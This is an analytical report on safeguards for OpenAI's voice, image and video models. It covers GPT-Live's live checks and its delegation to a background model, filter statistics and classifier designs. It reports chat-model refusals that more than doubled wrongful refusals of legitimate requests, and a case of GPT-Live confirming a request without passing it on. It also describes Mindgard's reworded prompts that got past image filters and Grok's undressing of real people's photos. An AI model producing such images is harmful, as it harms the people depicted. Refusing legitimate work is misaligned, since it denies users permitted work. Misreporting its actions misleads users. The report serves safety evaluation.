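GPT-Live is designed for conversations in which people interrupt, which makes some old problems more common. Testers had seen anecdotal signs that GPT-4o's safety weakened when people interrupted it. GPT-Live also says "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user talks. If a user is describing a plan to drive home after six beers, a "yeah" at the wrong moment could come across as approval, and no text filter would flag the word.

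OpenAI's system checks both sides of the conversation as it happens. When it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the model towards a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text on the screen, or end the call in higher-risk cases. In biology and chemistry, automated monitors can also end the call or degrade the service for someone who repeatedly abuses it. OpenAI does not explain how the steering works.

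The range of responses is probably the most important change since 2024. When GPT-4o's voice classifier raised a false alarm, the user lost the conversation. If a false alarm only makes the model more careful, the developer can set the classifier to react to weaker evidence, and therefore sooner. Frequent false flags are acceptable in the first stage of Anthropic's text classifiers for a similar reason.

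Even a low rate of wrongly ended calls would still affect many people. OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week use features such as Voice and Dictation. If 100 million of them held one voice conversation a week, and the system wrongly ended one in a thousand, 100,000 people would lose a call every week.

OpenAI trained the model to behave in age-appropriate ways with younger users. Parents can turn off ChatGPT Voice for a teenager, and the company may notify them when there are signs of possible self-harm.

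### Passing hard questions to a text model

GPT-Live sends requests that need search, reasoning or longer work to a stronger model in the background, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. For dangerous knowledge, this restores some of the safety of the old cascaded pipeline, because the background model has its own refusal training and safeguards and takes long enough to answer that a check can finish. GPT-Live can keep talking with the user in the meantime.

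OpenAI relies on this for its risk classification. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews launches, concluded that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly reach High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement without delegation. With delegation, the experience "inherits the safeguards" of the background model.

The weak point is that GPT-Live itself decides whether to delegate. If it answers a dangerous question without delegating, the background model's safeguards don't apply. The live checks still do, and GPT-Live probably has less knowledge than the flagship, so its unaided answer would be less useful to a weapon-maker. But delegation does sometimes fail. Some developers found that GPT-Live-1 confirmed a request aloud without passing it on, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*, a Spanish-language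 news report.

The background model also depends on what the voice model or the application sends it. If they send text, that text has the same gaps as any other transcript.

### Results on real and synthetic speech

OpenAI built two new test sets for GPT-Live. One uses recordings from people who agreed to share their voice conversations. The other uses difficult prompts that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. The table gives safety scores, where 1 is best, for the older models behind Advanced Voice Mode and then for the GPT-Live models that replaced them. The "mini" models are the smaller versions for free users.

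| Category | Real speech, main model | Real speech, mini | Synthetic speech, main model | Synthetic speech, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
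| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |

Scores on illicit behaviour showed a large and consistent improvement. On real speech, the main model fell 0.03 short of a perfect score, compared with 0.26 before. OpenAI ran these tests with delegation, as in the real product, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-5.5.

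OpenAI's choice of tests also favours the new models, because it built each category around cases in which the older models had not given ideal answers. Two equally safe models might each fail on a different tenth of all requests. If they were tested only on the requests that the first one fails, the second would look far better. OpenAI's selection can't have been that extreme, since the older models still scored above 0.9 on some tests, but it biases the comparison in the same direction.

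GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on emotional reliance in real conversations, down from its predecessor's 0.88. The decline is more notable than its size suggests because the test favored GPT-Live-1. OpenAI notes that neither this decline nor the smaller one in sexual content for the mini model is statistically significant. But if each conversation either passed or failed and the two samples were independent, a drop from 0.88 to 0.82 would be significant at the 5% level with about 270 conversations per model, so the test was probably smaller than that. With 200 conversations per model, the 95% interval would run from a 13-point decline to a 1-point improvement, so the result would not rule out a sizeable decline.

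The same model's score for emotional reliance was 0.72 on real recordings and 0.91 on synthetic speech. OpenAI says such differences arise because synthetic prompts pose clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are more ambiguous, have longer histories, and include persistent users. I find this convincing, so I would trust the real recordings more for harms that develop slowly.

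However, it is unclear whether the model received the audio in the test on real speech. OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, then generating the model's response, and then grading it. If the model received only the transcript, the test did not check how it responds to sound.

None of these scores measures over-refusal. A model that declined more harmless requests would do just as well on them, or better.

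People who want to share their camera get the older models, which have lower scores. A camera also makes the check harder. Someone might point a phone at two bottles of cleaning fluid and ask, "Can I mix these?" The system can't judge the question from the spoken words alone, and it has well under a second to combine them with the labels.

### What the testers attacked

OpenAI brought in more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, to test GPT-4o. Testing ran in four phases from March to June 2024. The first three phases used an internal tool. In the last phase, 65 people talked to near-final versions of the model through the iPhone app, in real time and over several turns.

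Internal and external testers attacked GPT-Live with no system-level safeguards in place. They first tested a version that had received no safety training, to get a baseline, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the model. Their tests included voices that sound like children, impersonation, speaker identification, scams and altered audio.

In the baseline, the model already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation, although these had needed their own defences in GPT-4o. It did not comply on sexual content, emotional reliance or self-harm, so OpenAI concentrated its work there. OpenAI reports that its fixes proved robust in the later rounds, but it gives no success rates.

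Testing a model without its filters is a harsh test of its training. The test is useful because filters fail, but it provides no evidence about the filters. No one has published how often the live checks miss something or how many words the user hears before the checks take effect.

### The October update

OpenAI replaced both models in October 2026 with GPT-Live-1.1 and a smaller version called Quip. Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026) describes better understanding of accents and of speech that switches between languages, along with new voices, including one modelled on grandmothers.

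OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for GPT-Live-1.1, and two news reports describe the results. According to kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new models performed broadly as well as their predecessors but did worse in four areas: sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI intends to investigate the causes and improve the scores in later releases. Diario TI, relying on an analysis by the site i-SCOOP, reports that the ChatGPT version declined significantly in four sensitive categories, while the version sold to developers improved on GPT-Live-1 in eight safety categories.

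Neither report gives the size of the declines. If the reports are right, though, safety moved in opposite directions in the two versions of GPT-Live-1.1, so a voice model's name is not enough to establish how safe it is. Differences in instructions or in fine-tuning for ChatGPT's personality could explain this, but that is a guess.

The emotional reliance score has now fallen twice. The first decline could have been chance, but a second makes that harder to believe. One plausible cause is that OpenAI keeps making the conversations more natural, which makes it easier for users to rely on the model emotionally. If so, a developer might have to choose between a better score and the natural conversation that sells the product.

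### Voice models inside other companies' products

Companies that build voice products on OpenAI's models share responsibility for the safeguards with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), which introduced GPT-Realtime-2 in May, describes classifiers that monitor sessions and can halt a conversation that violates OpenAI's content guidelines. Developers can add their own guardrails, and they must tell users that they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious.

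GPT-Realtime-2 accepts up to 128,000 tokens of context, four times the previous limit, so calls can be longer and more complicated. A classifier that checks only the last few seconds would miss a request spread over half an hour, but rechecking the whole call each time requires much more processing.

In September OpenAI also offered GPT-Live-1 to developers, which weakens the argument from delegation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that the developer picks the background model, which can come from another company. In that case a delegated question gets whatever safeguards that model has, possibly none. For dangerous knowledge this may not matter much, since anyone with access to an unguarded model could type the question into it.

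The voice matters more for fraud, because it is what the attacker lacks. GPT-Live-1 works over the telephone, and developers can set its tone, pace and style. They can also apply for a custom voice through OpenAI's sales team, so a human decision about who qualifies now provides some of the protection that the fixed list of voices provided in 2024. The classifier's method could still work, since a custom voice is just one more entry on the list, but only if OpenAI establishes that the applicant has a right to the voice.

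Since 31 July, supported GPT-Live audio has also carried SynthID, a watermark that Google DeepMind developed, and OpenAI's public tool can detect it in audio files. The tool can help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording, but not someone who needs to check a phone call as it happens.

OpenAI's results can't substitute for results from its competitors. Diario TI reports that Phonic 1 scored 87.1 and Grok Voice 3.0 scored 86.9 on a voice index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra at 83.2. The comparison didn't include Google's Gemini Live. The index ranks voice agents by performance, so a high score doesn't show how a system handles harmful requests.

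### Whether voice safeguards match those for text

OpenAI describes GPT-Live's system-level protections as "designed to be on par with the existing safety stack for text models". To check whether they meet this design goal, a tester would give the same requests to ChatGPT in writing and to GPT-Live in speech, with every safeguard switched on, and compare the harmful answers and the wrongly blocked ones.

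OpenAI's published tests compare GPT-Live with the previous voice models. GPT-Live was safer than Advanced Voice Mode on most of the difficult cases that OpenAI selected, which is a real improvement, but it could still be much less safe than a text conversation. The 2024 GPT-4o card compared typed and spoken requests and reported a two-point gap, but the GPT-Live card has no such comparison. OpenAI also ran and graded the tests itself. Outsiders took part in the red teaming, but they worked without the system-level protections that the claim is about.

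The claim is most believable for hard scientific questions, because GPT-Live is likely to send those to a text model, which applies its own safeguards. It is least believable when the voice model answers on its own in a long, emotional conversation, where the check has the least time, the transcript leaves out the most, and the scores on real speech went down.

Biological and chemical weapons are a particular gap. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less safe on such subjects when a synthetic voice read the prompts aloud than when they were typed. OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live have no separate score for these weapons.

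## Checking images and video that a model generates

An image is easier to check than a live voice, because the system can hold it back until the check has finished. Even the fastest setting of OpenAI's newest image generator takes about six seconds to produce an image, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), so another second of checking adds little to the user's wait. Most requests are typed, so a developer can also filter the text before generation and check the image afterward.

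OpenAI's system cards show roughly how much each of its image safety checks adds. They cover the generator built into GPT-4o (March 2025), ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026), Images 2.5 (September 2026) and Images 2.6 (November 2026).

### The checks on one request

Suppose that someone uploads a photograph of a colleague at a party and types "Swap her drink for a syringe."

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes checks before and after image generation. The chat model receives the request first and can decline to start the image generator. If it proceeds, text and image classifiers check the prompt and any photograph supplied with it, and can stop the generator before it runs. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a safety reasoning model then check the finished image. The reasoning model applies OpenAI's written content policies to images as well as text. If either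 check finds a violation, the system blocks the image.

Later versions keep this order but change the checks. For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran the safety reasoning model on all of the generator's inputs as well as its outputs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each Images 2.5 request against policy before generation, and another check looks for malicious edits by considering the uploaded image and prompt together. The syringe request needs that combined check because the photograph is harmless on its own, and the sentence would be acceptable if the picture showed an actor on a film set.

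Uploads are also compared with known illegal images. For GPT-4o's generator, OpenAI used Safer, a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. When Safer found a confirmed match, OpenAI rejected the upload, reported it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and banned the account. Because that comparison misses new images, OpenAI also ran Thorn's classifier for unknown abuse images on uploads and the generator's output.

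Few outsiders could judge how well such classifiers work. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its own abuse-image classifier, with sections on offline and online tests, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) call this rare, because platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find previously unidentified abuse images.

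### What the chat model's refusals cost

GPT-4o's image generator raised more concern than OpenAI's earlier DALL·E models because it could alter photographs that users uploaded, produce photorealistic pictures, and draw diagrams with legible text. The OpenAI addendum mentions weapon schematics as one possible result.

OpenAI tested the filters with and without refusals by the chat model. It used thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round the safeguards, a similar number of automatically generated conversations, and a set of text prompts meant to resemble real use. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates.

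| Test set | Violating output, filters only (%) | Violating output, with refusals (%) | Legitimate requests refused, filters only (%) | Legitimate requests refused, with refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Automated conversations | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

On the human testers' set, the chat model's refusals stopped about a third of the violations that the filters missed, but more than doubled wrongful refusals. If the scores are simple shares, the chat model stopped 16 more violations per 1,000 harmful requests and refused 85 more requests per 1,000 legitimate ones. Both effects were largest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where violations on the human testers' examples fell from 8.6% to 4.8% and wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%.

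One likely reason for the wrongful refusals is that the chat model has to decide from the request alone. A description of a battle scene sounds violent, but OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic and fictional contexts, so it may be necessary to generate the picture and run an output check to tell whether it is acceptable. These were difficult test prompts, though, and the refusals made almost no difference in either direction on the set that resembled real use.

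Instructions for illicit activities, the category closest to dangerous knowledge, had the least evidence. OpenAI reports a safety score of 0.999 on only 25 examples from human testers. A share of 25 can only be a multiple of 0.04, so the score presumably means that none of them produced a violation. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. On 309 automated examples, 2.8% produced a violation with filters alone and 2.3% with the chat model's refusals added.

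### What a prompt filter misses

The test of Images 2.0 shows how far the prompt layer and the image layer overlap, which most safety reports leave open. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce violating images, generated the images, and had an automated grader judge each one ten times, using the consensus. For each violating image, OpenAI then worked out whether the prompt layer would have caught the request and whether the image layer would have caught the image.

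OpenAI did this for standard mode and for thinking mode, in which the system reasons, searches the web and plans before it draws. Thinking mode produced too few violations at first, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get enough.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
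| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

A developer that relied on the prompt layer alone would have let through 156 of the 685 violating images in standard mode (22.8%) and 242 of the 464 in thinking mode (52.2%). These figures are the most direct published measure of how many violating images a developer misses by checking only the text of a request.

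By itself, the image layer did better than the prompt layer, but it would have missed 87 and 107 pictures. The prompt layer caught 60 and 49 of those, respectively, so it is worth keeping.

If the two layers failed independently, the number of pictures that both missed would be the total multiplied by the two miss rates:

- standard mode: 685 × 0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 20
- thinking mode: 464 × 0.522 × 0.231 ≈ 56

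The observed numbers were 27 and 58. In thinking mode, the observed number matches the prediction almost exactly. In standard mode, the layers failed together slightly more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the difference is borderline significant (chi-squared test, *p* ≈ 0.05).

This is a much better result than the invented voice example, in which bad audio weakened the filter and the main model together, so multiplying the averages understated the failures threefold. A prompt check and an image check examine different things. A prompt that hides its purpose doesn't make the finished image harder to recognise, and an image with an ambiguous detail may come from a blunt prompt. But OpenAI measured this on a fixed set of prompts. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it gets past one layer, and then works on the other, would be looking for cases where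 both fail, so a calculation that assumes the layers fail independently would no longer describe their chances.

### Why recall fell in thinking mode

The two modes were about equally safe, although the safeguards' recall fell from 96.1% in standard mode to 87.5% in thinking mode. In standard mode, 22.0% of the images broke a rule and the safeguards missed 3.9% of those, so about 0.87% of all the images were violations that would have reached a user. In thinking mode, 6.7% broke a rule and the safeguards missed 12.5% of those, which comes to 0.84%.

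OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. That probably removes the most blatant cases first, because they are the easiest to recognise, and leaves the later layers with a smaller and harder set. The prompt layer's performance fell the most. This may also be because thinking mode can expand a short request into a detailed picture, so that less of the harmful content is in the user's words. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

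Readers can therefore learn little about a filter from its recall unless they also know what content reaches it. A developer could raise the recall of its image layer by making the generator less safe, which would give the layer more easy violations to catch.

The test has two other weaknesses. An automated grader decided which images counted as violations, so any violations that both the grader and the safety reasoning model missed are not among the 685. OpenAI also reported how often it blocked legitimate requests in 2025 but gives no such figure for Images 2.0 or 2.5, so these tables would look the same even if the filter blocked twice as many harmless pictures.

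### A biological policy for pictures

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 for biological risks, since a clear diagram can teach someone a procedure, but not for cybersecurity risks, because an image model can't run code.

A bioweapons expert found some of the resulting infographics accurate enough to help a novice, but OpenAI did not say how many images the expert reviewed or how many were accurate.

The company therefore set its safeguards as though the generator had High capability in biology. The safety reasoning model checks every input and output against a version of the biological-risk policy written for images, so a diagram uploaded for editing gets the same check as a new one. OpenAI also uses the image monitor's flags when it reviews accounts. This helps because someone could request a procedure one harmless-looking panel at a time, which a per-image filter can't catch.

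OpenAI put together 772 images in this risk category to test the image monitor. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its live text monitors for biology, but gives no figures for either system. The set was large enough to give useful figures. Even if only half of the images broke the policy, a measured recall of 95% would have had a margin of error of about two points.

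It is also unclear whether the 772 images included harmless ones, which a test of precision needs to show how often the monitor flags images wrongly. If every image broke the policy, precision would have been 100% by definition and wouldn't show how the monitor treats a student's diagram of a cell. If the set included harmless biology pictures, fewer than 772 were dangerous, and OpenAI doesn't say how many.

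The claim of "comparable" performance may well be true. If so, it would be an important result, because OpenAI would have extended a text safeguard to pictures in its most dangerous subject without much loss. But nobody outside the company can check the claim, or find out later whether the monitor has got worse.

### Answering exam questions in a drawing

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on the questions it uses to measure the biological and cyber capabilities of language models. The model had to answer each question with an image containing a visible scratchpad of written reasoning and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, by the same criteria it uses for text.

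The scratchpad presumably matters because language models do better on hard questions when they can work through the steps first, and an image model can only do that in the picture. The method uses the same questions and thresholds for image and language models. Both versions of the generator, the more detailed Sunburst and the faster Flare, fell below High in biology and cybersecurity, though OpenAI does not give their scores.

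It was sensible to test cybersecurity this time instead of ruling it out, because a user can copy code out of a generated picture and run it, even though the model can't.

The biology result is weaker evidence than it may seem. A correct answer counts as wrong if the model draws it illegibly, so the test may understate the model's knowledge. The test also doesn't measure what worried the expert in April. A model could do badly on written questions about laboratory work and still draw an accurate, easy-to-follow chart of a procedure, particularly if a stronger model in the same product had researched the content. Thinking mode in Images 2.0 already had access to web search and reasoning.

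OpenAI kept the safeguards anyway, calling this a precaution and citing its approach for Images 2.0. It tested the image monitor again, this time without stating the size of the test set, and again found it "comparable" to the text monitors. Keeping the safeguards seems right given the gap between the two kinds of test, and dropping them would have saved little because OpenAI had already built them.

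### How often Images 2.5 fails

In a test using prompts written to produce violations, Sunburst showed the user an unsafe image 1.09% of the time and Flare 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI says none of these differences is statistically significant.

It compared the models with McNemar's test, which suits cases where two systems receive the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which the systems had different outcomes, and measures whether those favour one system more than chance would. With so few unsafe images from either system, few prompts remained to compare. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the model itself. Sunburst produced a safe picture in 77.0% of its attempts, against 75.2% for Images 2.0, a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

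The results vary more by policy than the averages suggest. The last column of this table, calculated from the previous two, gives the share of Sunburst's unsafe outcomes that the safeguards blocked.

| Policy | Safe image (%) | Unsafe, blocked (%) | Unsafe, shown (%) | Share of unsafe blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 | 99 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 | 97 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 | 96 |
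| Political | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 | 96 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 | 95 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 | 94 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 | 78 |
| All prompts | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 | 95 |

Preventing sexual images depends almost entirely on the filters. Only about one in ten prompts in this category produced a safe picture, and the filters blocked nearly all the rest. In the other categories, the model avoided the violation most of the time without the filters. If an outage or a clever prompt disabled the filters, sexual images would be the violation most likely to get through.

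The safeguards were weakest on wrongdoing, where they blocked 78% of Sunburst's unsafe outcomes and about 74% of Flare's. Whether a picture helps someone commit a crime depends on what it explains, which is harder to recognise than nudity. Pictures in this category are also the most likely to contain the kind of information that text safeguards are meant to block.

Each of these rows is based on only a few failures. The percentages for wrongdoing are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, on which Images 2.0, Sunburst and Flare would have shown 6, 7 and 8 unsafe images. Those for extremism are consistent with a set of 39, in which case the fall from 2.56% for Images 2.0 to zero for both new models is a difference of one image. OpenAI notes that the automated labels may be wrong, that sample sizes differ between policies, and that the findings apply only to one fixed set of adversarial prompts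 and to the models and safeguards as they were when it tested them.

The rates also don't measure how many unsafe images reach users, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. But even a tiny share of bad requests matters when users create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one request in 100,000 (an invented figure) were as difficult as the test prompts and 1.09% of those succeeded, the system would show about 440 violating images a week.

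### An innocent prompt with a gruesome result

Outside testers have found failures that a fixed test set may not cover. In June 2026 the BBC reported on work by Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. According to MyJoyOnline's version of the report, *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, Mindgard's researchers slightly altered a popular joke prompt, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, generated images of graphic injuries, sexualised poses and scenes suggesting sexual violence.

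The prompt didn't specify any subject. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, described it as a perfectly innocent-looking instruction, so a prompt filter had nothing to detect and only later checks could have stopped the request. The chat model didn't decline, and the output check passed the pictures. The 22.8% and 52.2% figures represent this sort of request, except that here the image layer failed as well.

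OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard said that prompts with further small changes still got through. The researchers had first told the company in May and received only an automated reply. They also said that an earlier weakness, which let users make nude images of real people by swapping in their faces, could still be exploited another way after OpenAI reported fixing it.

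Mindgard sells this kind of testing. The BBC report gives no success rate, so the episode can't be compared with OpenAI's percentages. But the episode does show that a fix aimed at a particular prompt can fail when someone rewords the prompt. The pictures were plainly violent whatever the wording, so a better output check would have caught the ones from reworded prompts too.

### When the pictures move

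Images 2.6, released on 4 November, can make animated GIFs. Mediasat explains that the model draws sequential frames on one sheet, and the frames then play in a loop.

A GIF can break a rule even if none of its frames does. For example, a cartoon man might make a throat-cutting gesture, though any single frame could show him adjusting his tie. According to Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report in Arabic, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that violations can arise from the motion or order of frames and remain hard to detect. OpenAI added controls specifically for GIFs, some stricter than those for still images.

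That is a reasonable way to handle a check the company knows is weak. If a classifier can't reliably tell a threat from a wave, a developer can refuse more of the requests that might produce threats, and accept that it will also refuse some requests for harmless waves.

Arab48 reports that on 3,077 difficult image prompts, the safeguards failed to block 1.72% of Sunburst's outputs and 2.14% of Flare's. Both figures are higher than those in the Images 2.5 card, but OpenAI says the overall differences from version 2.5 are not statistically significant. A rise from the older Sunburst's published 1.09% to 1.72% would probably be significant on a test of this size, so the older models likely did worse on the new test than on the old one. Comparing the two cards' figures directly would therefore suggest a decline that OpenAI's own comparison doesn't support.

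Full video is harder to check than a single image. Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, also generates sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a system that checks frames from the video, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the audio. The written description lets a text classifier judge events that unfold over time. For example, it can record that a man pushes someone off a ledge even when no frame shows the push clearly. The transcript has the same gaps as it does in voice products.

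OpenAI tested these checks by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 that complies with requests instead of refusing, so that the filters had to do all the work:

| Content | Violating videos blocked (%) | Legitimate videos wrongly blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0 | 3.8 |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4 | 2.4 |
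| Self-harm | 99.7 | 5.4 |
| Violence and gore | 95.1 | 3.0 |
| Political persuasion | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 | 0.9 |

The filters missed between 0.3% and 4.9% of violating videos, which is close to the overall miss rate for still images in Images 2.0 (3.9%). This suggests that checking frames, descriptions and transcripts together works roughly as well for short clips as an image check does for a picture. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used different prompts and graders. The Sora 2 card doesn't report results for instructions in wrongdoing, the category where Images 2.5 did worst, or any test of whether a video could teach dangerous biology.

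### Pictures of real people

Some of OpenAI's rules about likeness limit what a product may do at all, and they differ from launch to launch. With DALL·E, OpenAI tried to prevent any image of a public figure. With GPT-4o's image generator, it allowed adult public figures because a blanket ban also blocks satire and history lessons. It also let people opt out. Six months later, it set stricter rules for video. Sora 2 launched by invitation, did not accept uploaded videos or generate public figures from text, and blocked real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo.

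The stricter rule for video makes sense because a consent rule only requires the system to check whether the person agreed. A filter has to recognise when a picture of someone is harmful, which may depend on context the system doesn't have. OpenAI concedes that users may find ways to bully someone that only the victim would recognise.

Rules of this kind still need a classifier. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI did not allow users to edit photographs of children, so it had to identify such photographs among the uploads. It adapted a classifier from the first version of Sora and tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. On a test set of almost 4,000 images, the classifier found 97% of the photorealistic children, with a precision of 80%.

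The classifier correctly labelled only 77.6% of the 919 photorealistic adults, and the published recall figures imply that it labelled nearly all the others, about a fifth of the adults in the set, as children. A young-looking woman could therefore be unable to edit her own picture. OpenAI openly accepted this trade-off, which is easy to defend because the opposite mistake could lead to an altered image of a child.

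Google gives its customers a similar choice. Its developer settings for the Veo video models have let them decide whether the output may show people and, if so, whether it may show only adults. That leaves part of the safeguard to each company that builds on the model.

Provenance tools help after an image has spread, when filters no longer can. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin, to generated images. A screenshot doesn't keep this metadata, so OpenAI added an invisible watermark in Images 2.0, and since Images 2.5 it has used Google DeepMind's SynthID. A watermark can help show that an image is fake, but that is little comfort to a person whose friends have already seen it.

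### Grok and the European ban

The sexualised images that people made with Grok show what happens when a product lets users edit photographs of real people and relies on a weak filter to catch abuse. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, the social network that shares an owner with Grok's developer, xAI, took ordinary photographs that other people had posted, mostly of women and sometimes of children, and had Grok undress the people in them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly in reply to the original photographs, where the people pictured and their followers could see them.

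X first limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, who could still make the same pictures as before. It later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and the European Commission opened formal investigations in January 2026.

A text filter would have been a poor defence because the same prompt, "Put her in a bikini", can be a fashion designer's harmless request about a drawing or a stranger's abusive request about a schoolteacher's holiday photograph. The system has to consider the words, the uploaded picture and whether the person in it is real, as OpenAI's combined check on edits does, or refuse this kind of edit. The face-swapping that Mindgard reported suggests that the combined check is also hard to get right.

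The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). To judge how close a generator is to complying, a regulator would want to know how often it produces sexual images of real people. OpenAI published a separate figure for Sora 2, whose filters missed 1.6% of such videos. For Images 2.5, it reported a single rate for a category called "other", which combined compromising depictions of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts.

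## Building classifiers that read more than text

Most of the checks described so far depend on a classifier. Developers use four classifier designs for pictures and sound, and a large product may combine all four.

| Design | What goes in | What training needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to text | A transcript or caption | Little beyond the existing text classifier | Harm that the conversion leaves out |
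| Guard model | The picture, recording or video, often with the user's question | Thousands of labelled examples in each medium | Content and rules unlike those in the training examples |
| Safety reasoning model | The content and a written policy | Practice at applying policies in general | Hazards it doesn't recognise, and checks that must be fast |
| Probe | The main model's activations | A few thousand labelled examples, run through the main model | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and changes to the main model |

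### Converting pictures to text

Converting inputs to text takes the least work, and it works well for speech. Kang and colleagues' transcript classifier roughly matched large audio models at judging what someone said.

A caption turns an image into text, as a transcript does for speech, but it loses far more information. A good transcript of ten seconds of speech contains nearly every word, while a caption of a garage names a few objects out of dozens, and the captioning model may not have the user's question when it writes the caption. If the caption mentions the shelves and the lawnmower but not the label on a small bottle, the text classifier can't take the label into account.

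Captions therefore set an upper limit on recall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that captions mention the dangerous detail in 70% of harmful pictures and the text classifier catches 95% of those. The system then catches 66.5% of harmful pictures, and a perfect text classifier would raise that only to 70%. A developer in this position should improve the captions, for instance by giving the captioning model the user's question.

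### Guard models

A guard model is a general model that a developer has fine-tuned to return a verdict, usually "safe", or "unsafe" with a category of harm. Researchers often use Meta's Llama Guard family as the baseline. The original 2023 version judged text, and Llama Guard 3 Vision added pictures in 2024. Llama Guard 4 combines the text and picture versions in one 12-billion-parameter model, which Meta made by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026).

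The scores below come from researchers who were presenting a rival guard, so they had an interest in Llama Guard doing badly.

*SingGuard* (2026) tested each guard on pictures with no accompanying text. Llama Guard 3 Vision's average F1 over six test sets was 0.47. It scored 0.83 on explicit pictures, 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so with perfect precision, a score of 0.0025 would mean that the guard caught about one weapon picture in 800.

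The paper's explanation is that guards trained mainly on text fail when the text is removed. A difference in rules may also explain some of the result. Llama Guard 4 follows a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry body. If its predecessor applied similar rules, that model had little reason to flag an ordinary photograph of a rifle. A test that labels every such photograph unsafe would then measure disagreement about policy as well as poor image recognition.

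SingGuard's own models did much better, averaging 0.903, 0.914 and 0.910 at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Making the guard bigger barely helped. The best competing open model, GuardReasoner-VL, scored 0.857. No guard scored above 0.87 on hateful memes, where the meaning depends on the picture and caption together.

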